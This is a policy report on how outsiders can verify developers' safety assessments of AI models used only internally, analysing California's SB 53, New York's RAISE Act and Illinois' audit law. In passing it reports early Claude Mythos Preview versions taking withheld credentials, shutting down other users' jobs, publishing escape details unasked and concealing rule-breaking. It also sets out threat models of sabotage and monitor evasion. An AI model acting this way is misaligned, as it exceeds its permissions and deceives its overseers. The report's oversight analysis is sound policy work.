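# Verifying safety assessments of AI models used only inside their developers

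## What internal use is and why outsiders cannot see it

Internal use, often called internal deployment, is the use of an artificial intelligence (AI) model by the staff and computer systems of the company that developed it. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI usually use their most capable models internally for weeks or months before offering them to anyone else, and they never release some of them. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. An internal-only model is one that nobody outside the developer can use, whether temporarily or permanently.

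Before or during internal use, a developer may carry out a safety assessment, which examines whether the model could cause severe harm. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have written rules that bear on these assessments to different degrees. But regulators mostly learn about internal use from the developers themselves, and it is not obvious how anyone else could check those reports.

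### From training to staff use

Developers first train a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots and coding assistants, on a very large body of text. They then train it further to follow instructions, use tools and behave as they intend. Along the way they save copies, called snapshots, and test them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual skill at breaking into computer systems, describes in detail what happens next.

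Anthropic let staff use snapshots of earlier models as soon as tests run during training suggested that they were ready. Staff could then run them in agentic tools, software in which a model carries out a chain of actions, such as editing files and running commands, with little human input. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic added a 24-hour period in which only a small group of testers could use the first deployable version, while a team of specialists looked for signs that it might act against the company from inside its own systems. Anthropic opened an early version to its staff on February 24, 2026. It then changed its training methods several times in response to bad behavior, some of which it had seen only in staff use, and newer versions replaced older ones. A few outside pilot users also received early versions. On April 7, Anthropic announced the model and offered it to a limited set of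 partners for defensive security work.

It is hard to say when Anthropic "deployed" the model. The date could be when the first tester typed a prompt, when the agentic tools became available, when the first outside pilot user arrived or when the model was announced in April. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026) collects statements from developers showing that staff also used several snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6, versions of Claude Opus 4.7 and an unfinished version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before the public could use any of them.

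Customers push a developer towards numbered versions that stay stable for a while. Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that staff exert much less of this pressure, and that a company can keep retraining an internal system on its own data and connecting it to other systems with no release date to mark the change. But a safety assessment describes a particular version. Most of the tests in the Mythos Preview card concern the final snapshot, but staff had spent much of the preceding six weeks working with earlier ones, and nearly all the serious incidents Anthropic recorded involved those earlier versions.

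### Rival definitions

Researchers disagree about what internal deployment means. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) counts a system as internally deployed if its developer makes it "available for access and/or usage exclusively for the developing organization". Kwon and Casper use nearly the same wording, and Meta's safety framework has a similar definition.

Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, reject that approach and define internal deployment by the work the model does. They count any model that the developer uses for privileged tasks, meaning "tasks that materially shape the developer's AI research, development, or operational infrastructure", whether or not customers can use it too. Their list includes AI research, producing training data, evaluating other models, safety research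 and maintaining core infrastructure. They reserve the term "unreleased models" for those that only the developer can access.

The exclusivity definition leaves out much of the internal use that matters. Suppose a model writes most of the code for training its successor. Once the developer starts selling access to the model, it no longer counts as internally deployed, although its work inside the company, its permissions and the opportunities for damage are unchanged. This is arguable, because Stix and colleagues write about AI systems rather than models, and a system includes the model and such things as its prompts and databases. A public model in a private setup might therefore count as a separate, exclusively internal system.

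The privileged-task definition omits some internal uses, such as reserving a powerful model for the developer's legal department or using it to study customers' behavior. Charnock and colleagues reply that developers are very likely to use any exclusive model for privileged tasks as well. This prediction is plausible, but outsiders have no ready way to test it.

Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, take a position between the two. They count every unreleased model, and they add public models that staff use with stronger capabilities, wider access or weaker safety filters than customers get. The three definitions sort some simple cases differently:

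| Case | Stix and colleagues | Charnock and colleagues | Delaney and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unreleased model writes training code for its successor | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A public model does the same work with permissions that customers never get | Doubtful | Yes | Yes |
| A public model, in the form customers get, evaluates other models | No | Yes | No |
| An unreleased model drafts contracts for the legal department | Yes | No | Yes |

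For verification, it helps to have separate terms for models in internal use and models that are internal-only. The soundness of an assessment matters for any model in internal use, public or not, but a model's existence is in doubt only if it is internal-only.

### How internal use differs from public use

Developers train public models to refuse harmful requests, place filters around them and restrict what customers may do. Inside the company they often work with "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, because researchers need to see what a model can do without safeguards. Anthropic made a helpful-only version of Mythos Preview and used it in a trial to test whether the model could help people plan laboratory work with viruses. There is a reasonable case for looser rules in-house, because the users are employees rather than anonymous strangers and the company controls the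 surroundings. But Stix and colleagues warn that developers may also be tempted to use weaker safeguards internally, because safeguards often make a model less capable and there is less commercial reason to perfect them for staff than for paying customers.

Access also differs. Customers use a model through an interface that limits and records what they do. Employees may be able to rewrite the model's standing instructions, let it read the company's private code, allow it to start training runs or connect it to other AI systems. In April 2025, Stix and colleagues had no public evidence of what developers allowed, and they presented this part of their analysis as speculation. The Mythos Preview card supplied some evidence a year later. Early versions of the model searched the memory of running programs and obtained passwords and keys that Anthropic had withheld, including some for its messaging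 and source-code services. In another case, a researcher asked the model to stop one evaluation job, and it shut down similar jobs belonging to every other user.

These cases also show that a model's tasks affect how far its faults can spread. A chatbot's bad answer to a customer misleads one person, but a model that evaluates other models, or writes the code that trains them, can pass its faults on to future systems.

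This combination of loose safeguards, wide access and important work creates several dangers. A thief who copied an internal-only model could remove any safeguards it had and run it beyond the developer's control. An employee or contractor could use an unrestricted model to mount a cyberattack or work on a biological weapon. The model itself could act against its developer's intentions, for example by sabotaging safety research or tampering with the training of its successor. A developer whose models speed up its own AI research could advance well beyond what governments have prepared for before anyone outside noticed.

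### The gap between internal and public models

Long internal use is not new. OpenAI had GPT-4 for about six months before releasing it in 2023, but the events of 2026 are better evidence of how far internal models are now ahead of public ones.

Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview for six weeks before the company announced it on April 7. The public learned of the model during that time only because of a data leak. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities*, reported on March 26 that the company had confirmed after the leak that it was testing a model more capable than any it had released. By then, staff had been using the model for a month.

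In August, Anthropic itself disclosed a model it called Model 2 in a periodic risk report, which ran to 186 pages according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Model 2 scored 62.8% on CoBench, one of Anthropic's own tests, against 50.3% for Claude Mythos 5, according to Gizchina's *Anthropic's Secret Model 2 Beats Mythos 5* (2026). Gizchina believed Model 2 was the company's next flagship, held back until it had finished the usual tests. In Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), however, Anthropic said that Model 2 was one of many exploratory models it trains and does not intend to release. Staff were nevertheless using it "heavily". Anthropic is the better authority on its own plans, but outsiders had to rely on its statements for the plans, the score and the extent of use. The same risk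 report also covered a Model 1, which the commentator thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, describes as broadly similar to Mythos 5 and not meant for wide use even inside the company.

Mathematical results are stronger evidence, because any competent mathematician can check a proof. In August Anthropic published a new bound, related to the Riemann hypothesis, that an unreleased research version of Claude had found while coordinating about 60 subordinate copies of itself. Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that by late November an Anthropic mathematician had presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis produced with an unreleased Claude. Mills also reported that an unreleased OpenAI model had helped to produce hundreds of mathematical proofs. Checking such a proof shows outsiders that the developer has some system capable of work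 of this standard, but not how many such models there are, what else they can do or which of the company's systems they can reach.

The gap may well become permanent for some models. Mills drew on more than two dozen sources, most of them unnamed, who described unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI as far more powerful than the public ones. They also described a debate over whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Some employees favor this for safety reasons. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", since a developer's responsibility begins in training and extends to its own use. A company whose model speeds up AI research also has a commercial reason not to sell competitors access to it.

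### What outsiders can observe

Once a model is public, many people examine it without being asked. Users complain when it misbehaves, outside researchers test it and publish the results, journalists write about its failures, and rival companies study it. A regulator can follow all of this without asking the developer for anything, and if the developer's safety assessment was badly wrong, somebody has a fair chance of noticing.

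None of these people can use an internal-only model. Kwon and Casper conclude that internal deployment generates no such signals and that information leaves the company only when the company chooses to disclose it. That is slightly overstated, given the leak in March and the breach of the AI company Hugging Face, in which unreleased models took part. But the public learns of leaks and break-ins by chance, usually late, and learns little from them about the models that caused no trouble. Regulators in some other dangerous industries do not rely on chance. Kwon and Casper mention the American nuclear regulator, which keeps inspectors at power plants, and drug companies, which must submit their trial plans to the government before testing begins.

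### Three questions of verification

Before relying on a developer's account of an internal model, an outsider has to determine whether the model exists, whether the developer assessed it when it should have, and whether the assessment is accurate. Each of these questions requires different evidence.

Outsiders first need to know that a model exists, because a regulator cannot ask for the assessment of a model it has never heard of. A leak, a published proof or a line in a company report may be enough to establish this. Checking whether the assessment was done on time requires dated records, such as when staff gained access and when testers finished, and a rule that sets when the assessment was due. Such a rule is hard to write because internal models change continuously and no single moment need count as deployment.

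Accuracy is by far the hardest to establish. A complete and timely document can still be wrong, even if the developer wrote it honestly, and an examiner generally needs the model itself, or at least records of how it behaved in use, to find the errors. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could understate the risks of its internal models if no outsider can check. They consider the incentive to mislead weak, because written statements leave a record that others can hold against the company later. But that record is useful only if contrary evidence eventually comes out, which may never happen for a model used only internally.

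Mythos Preview illustrates the last point. The model's existence has been public since April 2026, and Anthropic assessed it before making it widely available to staff. During the 24-hour review, the team ran about a dozen lines of testing, including a replay of a week of real prompts from the company's coding agents. The team found no sign that the model was pursuing hidden goals and recommended going ahead. A few dozen significant incidents then occurred during internal use. In one, testers had told an early version to try to escape from a sealed-off computer, and it also posted details of its method on public websites without being asked. In a few others, the model concealed that it had broken a rule. Anthropic later wrote that the review had missed the most concerning behavior, partly because the tests included too few of the long working sessions in which it appeared, and that the company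 had not known how risky the early versions were when it gave them to staff. Outsiders know all this because Anthropic chose to publish it, six weeks after internal use began.

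## California's confidential summaries of internal-use risk

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It requires the largest developers to periodically send the state a confidential summary of the catastrophic risks they have assessed in their internal use of AI (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 53*, 2025). The summaries go to the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which coordinates the state's response to disasters.

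### Which developers must report

The duty applies to a "large frontier developer", which is a company that meets two tests. First, it must have trained, or begun to train, a frontier model, which SB 53 defines as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The total includes operations the company still intends to carry out, as well as those used for later fine-tuning and other substantial changes to the model. Second, the company and its affiliates must together have had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

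The duty covers both public and unreleased frontier models, because the statute refers to "internal use" regardless of who else can use the model. It doesn't cover a model trained with fewer operations than the statutory threshold, however capable the model is. The revenue test could also exempt a developer that uses its models only internally. A laboratory that raised billions from investors, kept its models for its own research and sold nothing would have little or no revenue, and would owe Cal OES no summary.

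Developers apply these tests to themselves, and the California Legislature seems to have recognized that this is a problem. It told the state's Department of Technology to recommend by January 1, 2027 whether to update the definitions, taking into account whether anyone other than the developer could verify that a company or model meets them.

### What developers publish and what they send

A large frontier developer must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how it handles catastrophic risk. Two of the ten required topics deal directly with internal use. The developer must describe how it reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when it decides whether to release a frontier model or "use it extensively internally", though SB 53 does not define "extensively". It must also describe how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a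 model gets around the company's oversight.

SB 53 defines "catastrophic risk" narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. Early versions of Claude Mythos Preview obtained passwords that Anthropic had withheld from them, but nobody was hurt. A developer would have to cover such behavior in an SB 53 assessment only if it thought the behavior could lead to harm on this scale.

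One sentence of the statute requires the developer to send Cal OES a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk resulting from internal use" every three months, or on "another reasonable schedule" that the developer chooses and communicates in writing. The developer does not need Cal OES's approval for the schedule, and the statute does not define "reasonable." Even three months is a long time for internal models. Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview for six weeks before its announcement, a period that could fall entirely between two summaries.

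SB 53 barely specifies what a summary of internal-use risk should contain. By contrast, when a large developer releases a frontier model, it must publish a report that summarizes its risk assessments, their results, the involvement of outside evaluators and the other steps it took under its framework. For internal use, the developer does not have to send Cal OES its test data or name its internal models. It can choose its own assessment method, and the law does not require anyone else to check the work.

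Legislators had considered stricter rules. Under an earlier draft of the bill, described in an analysis for a California State Assembly committee, outside auditors would have checked every year from 2030 whether developers followed their own safety protocols. The final law does not require these audits. According to a later analysis for the Assembly, amendments also removed internal-use risk assessments from the bill's public disclosure requirements and required the confidential summaries instead.

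### Whether a developer can skip the assessment

The rule on summaries requires a summary of "any assessment", so it could be read as allowing a developer that made no assessment to send Cal OES nothing.

SB 53's framework requirements make this reading harder to exploit. The framework must cover the assessment of internal-use risk, and the developer must follow it. If the developer has promised to assess every frontier model before staff use it widely, skipping an assessment is a separate violation of SB 53. A framework without any commitment to assess would be hard to reconcile with the list of required topics, and anyone could read it and complain.

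However, the developer decides what to promise. It might undertake to assess internal use once a year, or only when a model passes a capability threshold that the developer has also set. It would then legally have nothing to summarize for long periods. It can also change the framework later if it publishes any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. A developer would therefore struggle to use this reading to justify never assessing internal use, but could fairly easily use it to justify assessing it rarely.

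SB 53 also does not require a developer to report that it made no assessment. If a quarter passes without a summary, the developer may have had nothing to assess, chosen a longer schedule or ignored the law. To find out which, Cal OES officials would have to check the developer's framework and any schedule it had sent them, then ask the developer. Requiring developers to file every quarter, even if only to state that they assessed nothing, would remove this uncertainty with very little extra work.

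### Who may read a summary

Cal OES must provide a confidential way to submit the summaries, protect them from unauthorized access, and restrict them to "personnel with a specific need to know the information". The Legislature exempted the summaries from the California Public Records Act, which lets anyone request state documents, so journalists and researchers cannot use it to obtain them. Its stated reason was that these assessments might contain information that could threaten public safety or hamper the response to an incident. The exemption does not stop a developer from publishing its own summary.

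SB 53 also created two other kinds of confidential report. Developers must report critical safety incidents, which are certain serious events involving their models, and certain employees can report dangers or violations. The statute has more to offer on what officials should do with these reports than on the summaries:

| | Internal-use summaries | Developers' incident reports | Employees' reports |
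|---|---|---|---|
| Must officials review them? | Not stated | Yes | Not stated |
| May officials pass them to legislators, the governor or the federal government? | Not stated | Yes | Yes |
| Must officials produce an annual anonymized report on them? | No | Yes, from 2027 | Yes, from 2027 |
| Can the public request them? | No | No | No |

Officials may pass incident reports to legislators, but CalMatters (2025) pointed out before SB 53 took effect that alleged trade secrets might be blacked out. Legislators have no stated right to see the internal-use summaries in any form, although they will have to decide whether the duty to submit them is working.

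It is unclear whether Cal OES may show a summary to the attorney general, the only official who can sue a developer under these rules. It probably may, because a state lawyer investigating a summary has a need to know what is in it, and the attorney general could otherwise hardly ever enforce the law against a false one. But one could argue that the Legislature meant Cal OES to keep the summaries to itself, because it named two other kinds of report that officials may pass on.

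### False statements and honest mistakes

SB 53 forbids frontier developers from making statements that are materially false or misleading about the catastrophic risks their models pose or how they manage those risks. A large developer is also forbidden from making such statements about whether it follows its framework. These bans cover private statements as well as public ones, so they apply to the summaries. A statement is exempt only if it was both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances, so a sincere belief without a reasonable basis is no defense. The maximum civil penalty is $1 million per violation, a tenth of the figure in an earlier version of the bill, according to the California State Assembly analysis.

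To expose a false summary, someone has to know what it contains and have evidence that contradicts it. At present, different people are likely to have the summary and the evidence. Cal OES officials can read the summary but do not have the test results. Engineers at the company may know that a test went badly but may never learn what their employer told the state. SB 53 protects some employees who report violations, but an employee who has not read the summary may not realize there is a violation to report.

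If the attorney general sued, the state could demand internal records through ordinary court procedure, but it would first need a reason to suspect the developer. By then, the records might no longer exist. When a developer redacts a document that SB 53 requires it to publish, it must keep the full text for five years, but it has no equivalent duty to keep the test results behind an internal-use summary.

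The ban also does little to protect against honest mistakes. If Anthropic had sent Cal OES a truthful summary immediately after its 24-hour review of Mythos Preview, the summary would have given officials little warning of the incidents that followed. The good-faith exception would very likely have protected the company. The exception is reasonable, since a law that punished honest errors would give developers a reason to investigate less. But it means a summary can comply with SB 53 and still be wrong about the danger.

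### The first year

Developers send their summaries through an online portal, which also accepts incident reports from developers and the public. The California Cybersecurity Integration Center, part of Cal OES, links to the portal from its page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page also directs developers there. The center's page quotes the statutory sentence requiring the summaries but offers no template or advice on what to include. The form inside the portal may include more detailed questions.

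Nothing about the summaries themselves appears to be public, including how many Cal OES has received, which developers sent them, and whether any developer chose a longer schedule. A developer on the default schedule would have owed about three by the end of September 2026. It is also unclear how many people at Cal OES read the summaries, or what expertise those people have. One of the few clues, from a list of authors, is that Michael Chen, who helped write a report on how California should carry out SB 53, has since moved to Cal OES.

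*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), published in November by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute, describes SB 53 as a law that trusts developers to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies verify their claims. The report recommends that California strengthen the field of outside evaluation, ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. None of these main recommendations is specific to the internal-use summaries, but a stronger field of evaluators could eventually help Cal OES check those summaries.

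Under SB 53, Cal OES receives a summary of internal-use risk from the developer, but the statute gives it no express power to demand the tests behind the summary or to examine the model. In September, the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) asked officials to study whether independent bodies should verify the frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that developers must file.

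The resulting recommendations, published in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), would have the state set baseline standards and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. This would include testing models not yet available outside the company. But the recommendations are not law. The day before their release, Moses (2026) wrote in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* that California did not require developers to undergo audits.

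For now, the summaries may be the state's only regular source of information about some models. Developers do not have to publish transparency reports on unreleased models. Such models took part in the Hugging Face breach, but *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state concluded the breach did not meet SB 53's threshold for an incident report.

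### What a fuller summary would contain

Charnock and colleagues have drawn up a list of 15 questions that could fill the gap in the statute. They intend it both for public documents and for confidential reports such as those under SB 53. The questions fall into four categories:

| Category | What the developer would report |
|---|---|
| Capabilities | How its internal models relate to its public ones, and where their abilities differ; their scores on tests relevant to AI research; their share of the computing power spent on running models internally |
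| Usage | What work the models do; how long they work without human direction; what proportion of changes to the training process human experts review, and how |
| Safety mitigations | What safeguards are in place; how the developer has tried to defeat them; how the models score on tests for misaligned behavior and on tests of how easily people can monitor them |
| Governance | Which uses are forbidden; what rules apply to staff; what bad behavior the developer watches for and how it would respond; how often it reviews its practices; who has access |

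Answering every question would be a burden, so the paper gives priority to four: what behavior the developer monitors and how it plans to respond, how internal and public models differ in ability, what safeguards are in place, and what proportion of training changes human experts review. It also calls for a new report whenever internal use changes significantly or every 90 days, whichever comes first. A developer could not wait until the end of the quarter to report a much more capable model.

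They considered asking how many internal deployments were active at once and how long each had lasted, but decided that these questions mattered less than what the models do and how the developer monitors them. This makes sense if officials only want to understand the risks of models they already know about, but it is harder to defend if they also want to find out which models exist. A complete list would commit the developer to a definite statement that a leak or an employee could later contradict. The list should not be difficult to produce, because the authors expect developers to compile an inventory of their internal models before answering the other questions.

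### One quarter, reported twice

The difference is easier to see in an example. Larkspur is an invented developer whose staff use an unreleased model called L-7. It also has a public model, L-6. Under SB 53, it might send Cal OES this bare summary:

> Between July and September 2026, Larkspur assessed catastrophic risk from internal use of its frontier models, in line with its published framework. We considered weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. We judge the risk low and our safeguards adequate. We will continue to monitor these risks.

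Nothing in the statute clearly rules out a summary this short, although Cal OES might object to it. If Larkspur answered the main questions that Charnock and colleagues propose, it might send this detailed summary instead:

> *Capabilities.* On July 6 we gave staff access to L-7, an unreleased model we made by training L-6 further. L-7 scores 88% on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of programming skill, and L-6 scores 81%. L-7 is also much better at finding software flaws. In September, L-7 used 62% of the computing power we spent running models internally, and L-6 used 25%. *Usage.* L-7 writes training code and evaluates other models. It often works for six hours without human direction. Human experts read and approved 40% of the changes to the training code for our next model. *Mitigations.* Another model reads every L-7 session and alerts our security team to suspicious actions. In August we trained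 a copy of L-7 to evade this monitor. It succeeded in 9 of 200 attempts. *Governance.* About 310 employees can use L-7. We do not allow it to alter model weights or change customer products. If it tries to, we suspend it within an hour and investigate. We review these rules every quarter.

Cal OES could check very little of either summary without Larkspur's help:

| Summary | Claim | What could check it | Can Cal OES obtain this on its own? |
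|---|---|---|---|
| Bare | Larkspur assessed the risk between July and September | Dated test records | No |
| Bare | The assessment followed the framework | The framework and the test records | Only the framework |
| Bare | The risk is low | Nothing conclusive, as Larkspur gives no measure of risk | No |
| Detailed | L-6 scores 81% | Repeating the test on the public model | Yes |
| Detailed | L-7 scores 88% | Repeating the test on L-7 | No |
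| Detailed | Experts approved 40% of training changes | The log of code changes | No |
| Detailed | A copy of L-7 evaded the monitor 9 times in 200 | The test records, or a repeat of the test | No |
| Detailed | About 310 employees can use L-7 | The company's access list | No |

The detailed summary is still much more useful, because other people could prove it wrong. An engineer with access to the log of code changes could show that experts had approved only 10% of them, but would find it far harder to show that Larkspur did not really judge the risk to be "low". The ban on false statements is also easier to enforce against a detailed summary, because Larkspur could defend a vague judgment as a reasonable opinion but would have trouble defending a number that its own records contradicted.

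Officials could also learn something from the figures before anyone verified them. If experts approved 40% of training changes in one quarter and 15% in the next, Cal OES could ask why. Because L-7 and L-6 together account for only 87% of the computing power, it could also ask what used the rest. The answer might be a few old models, or an L-8 that Larkspur had not mentioned. Larkspur could hide an L-8 by inventing figures that add up to 100%, but that would be a specific lie, whereas the bare summary lets it leave out L-8 without writing anything false.

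### Objections from secrecy

Developers have some good reasons to keep this information confidential, which Charnock and colleagues list by category. Details of a model's origins could alert competitors to a new training run long before release. A public report that a developer had moved much of its computing power to internal work might push its rivals to do the same. A description of where models fit into the training process could reveal valuable methods.

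Their usual answer is to publish a general account and give the details only to regulators or trusted evaluators. They also suggest delaying some disclosures or replacing exact computing figures with broad measures. Developers have already released such information without obvious harm. Anthropic has said Mythos Preview made its staff about four times as productive on average, and OpenAI has said its researchers used its coding model Codex to monitor and debug a Codex training run.

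These objections are mostly about publication, and competitors cannot read the summaries submitted under SB 53, so the objections are a weak defense of keeping those summaries bare. The Legislature has already given developers the secrecy they wanted, and it could reasonably have asked for more detail in return.

The security objection is harder to dismiss, because a precise description of how a company monitors its models would help a thief, a malicious employee or a model trying to avoid detection. Sending it to a government office creates another copy that someone could steal. The paper recommends encrypted transfer and other methods that auditors already use. It also distinguishes between training methods that shape a model's behavior, which developers can usually describe safely, and the workings of specific safeguards, which need more protection. An official could also read the most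 sensitive records at the developer's offices without taking a copy.

There is some evidence that keeping safeguards completely secret also has drawbacks. David Rein, of the evaluation organization METR, spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several vulnerabilities that Anthropic's staff had not found. An outsider without access could not have looked for them.

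Developers may also fear embarrassment. The paper acknowledges that confidentiality cannot fully solve this, because a regulator might be alarmed by what it reads, and that a developer may look less closely at its own practices if it has to disclose what it finds. SB 53 makes this problem worse by asking only for summaries of assessments that the developer has made, so a developer that investigates less has less to send. Requiring answers to a fixed set of questions every quarter, whether or not the developer had made an assessment, would weaken that incentive.

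## Registration and the timing of reassessment

Under SB 53, developers must determine for themselves whether the law covers them and when their assessments are due. From January 2027, New York and Illinois will require large developers to register with the state, and Illinois will also require yearly audits from 2028. Regulators can use registration to identify which companies to watch. But none of the three laws requires developers to list their models or sets a clear point at which a changing internal model needs a new assessment.

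### The circular problem

A regulator usually works out whether a law covers a company, demands its records, checks them and then penalizes any violation. Kwon and Casper argue that this sequence fails for models used only internally. Coverage may depend on how much computing power a developer used in training, or on what its models can do. Those facts are in the developer's records, which officials cannot demand until they have established that the law applies.

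The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a bill in the U.S. Congress, would create a testing program in the Department of Energy for systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. Every developer of such a system "for use in interstate or foreign commerce" would have to take part, starting when it took steps to begin a training run. If the department asked, the developer would have to hand over the system's code, training data and weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves). No state has comparable powers over internal models. But the bill has no registration requirement, so the department would have to find the developers itself. The bill's ban on deploying a system without taking part in the program would not help with models used only internally, because it applies only when a developer gives access to someone outside the company.

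The bill would also fine developers at least $1 million a day for failing to take part or refusing a request, whether or not they had released anything. Kwon and Casper are therefore not quite right to conclude that it has no way to enforce its rules against systems that stay inside the company. A developer might argue that a model used only for its own research is not for use in commerce, but the bill's main weakness is that a company could owe the fine for years without anyone in government knowing. The U.S. Congress had not passed the bill as of February 2026.

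The problem is less severe for companies than for models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are known to train frontier models, and an official with the power to demand information could ask each of them to list all its models above the threshold. The official would not need to know the models' names, but would have no independent way to tell whether each list was complete.

### New York's register of developers

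New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) requires developers to identify themselves, which is the easier part of the problem. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 but objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). In March 2026 she signed amendments that brought the act close to SB 53. The amended act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

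*N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* prohibits a large frontier developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model even partly in New York until it has filed a disclosure statement with an office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The statement must give the developer's names and addresses, its main owners and three contacts, one of whom receives inquiries from officials, but it does not have to name any models. The developer must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if ownership of the model changes or the reported information changes materially. Starting to use a much more capable model internally would therefore not require a new filing, although opening an office in Albany could.

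The office may also be able to require a list of frontier models in training or internal use. The statement must contain "all the information required by the office", and Davis Wright Tremaine describes the department's power to make rules as broad. Developers might object that the contents the Legislature listed concern companies, not models, but the quoted wording gives the office a reasonable argument.

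The penalty for not registering is mild. The office may charge $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1% of the revenue of even the smallest company that the law covers. The attorney general might also seek up to $1 million for a first violation, if a court finds that *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427* covers the statement. Publicity may matter more than these penalties, because the office must publish the names of registered developers, and an employee or a rival could notice that a company is missing. Registered developers also pay the office's operating costs, which should make it easier for the office to hire people who can understand what developers send.

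Developers still decide for themselves whether they meet the tests for registration. Kwon and Casper point out that the law covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. A company whose public model is available there would have to register, but it could argue that the law did not cover a model its staff trained and used entirely in California.

*N.Y. General Business Law Section 1422* also requires large developers to send the office summaries of internal-use risk every three months, unless the office agrees to another schedule. In California, the developer can choose a different schedule itself. New York's office may share the summaries with other agencies and must consider sending them to the attorney general. SB 53 does not specify whether California's officials may do either.

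### Illinois adds an audit

The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the laws in all three states as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Illinois also became the first state to require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) by the law firm Skadden. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law on July 6, 2026.

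The audit required by the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* covers internal use, although the audit provisions never mention it. The auditor examines compliance with an entire section of the law, which requires developers to have a safety framework that covers internal use and to send the state summaries of internal-use risk. The auditor would therefore have to check whether the developer assessed its internal models as it promised in its framework. The auditor could use test records and access logs to establish whether an assessment came before or after staff started using a model. Neither California nor New York requires an outsider to check this.

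It is less clear whether the audit would also show that an assessment was accurate. The same section forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, so an auditor arguably has to consider whether the summaries are true. But checking compliance does not necessarily require repeating the tests. The auditor is entitled to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, and a developer could dispute whether that includes access to the model. A developer would probably pass the audit if it followed its framework, even if the framework was weak.

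The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and payment cannot depend on the result. The developer may require the auditor to work on its premises and forbid copying. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the report and send one to the state within 30 days of receiving the report. It must keep the full report for as long as a frontier model "is deployed", plus five years. The law defines deployment as making a model available to a third party, so it is unclear how long a developer must keep findings about a model it never releases.

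Illinois also copied New York's registration system, but with renewal every year instead of every two years. In the version of the bill that passed the Illinois Senate, the fine for not registering was $1,000 a day, as in New York, and a developer that failed to get an audit faced penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

These duties start at different times:

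| Law | Registration | Internal-use summaries | Independent audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Not required | Since January 2026 | Not required |
| New York's RAISE Act | From January 1, 2027 | From January 1, 2027 | Not required |
| Illinois' act | From January 1, 2027 | Apparently from January 1, 2027 | From January 1, 2028 |
| Proposed federal act | Not required | Not required | Not required, but the government would test systems itself |

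Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) confirms the dates for registration and audits in Illinois. The date for summaries is less certain because the act doesn't specify one, but the duty seems to begin when the act takes effect. Developers do not need an Illinois framework until 2028, so for a year Illinois could require summaries of any assessments they make without requiring them to commit to making any. This matters little for developers that already have a framework under SB 53.

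### What "extensively" means

New York and Illinois adopted SB 53's rule that a framework must cover the developer's review when deciding to use a model "extensively internally", but none of the three laws defines "extensively". Kwon and Casper suggest it could refer to factors such as how long or how much staff use a model, how closely the developer connects it to other systems and how far the company relies on the model's work.

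These readings can give very different answers. Counting users would miss the unreleased research version of Claude that coordinated about 60 copies of itself on a mathematical problem, if only one or two researchers were directing it. Counting computing power would include that project but could miss a model that runs for a few minutes each day to approve changes to training code. Reliance on the model's work is probably the best indicator of danger, but it is the hardest to measure.

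The wording also assumes that somebody decides to use the model extensively. Staff might instead start by giving it small experiments, then use it to check code, and eventually depend on it for most of their work. If no manager ever approved "extensive" use, the developer could say that no review was ever due.

Even light internal use is partly covered, because the frameworks must separately cover catastrophic risk from any amount of internal use, and the summaries cover any assessment of that risk. The word "extensively" affects only when the developer reviews its assessments and safeguards. Since the developer writes the framework, it can define the word there, and could make its promise checkable by giving a number, such as 100 users or 5% of its computing power. From 2028, auditors in Illinois may have to decide what a developer meant if it gave no number.

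### Choosing an event that triggers reassessment

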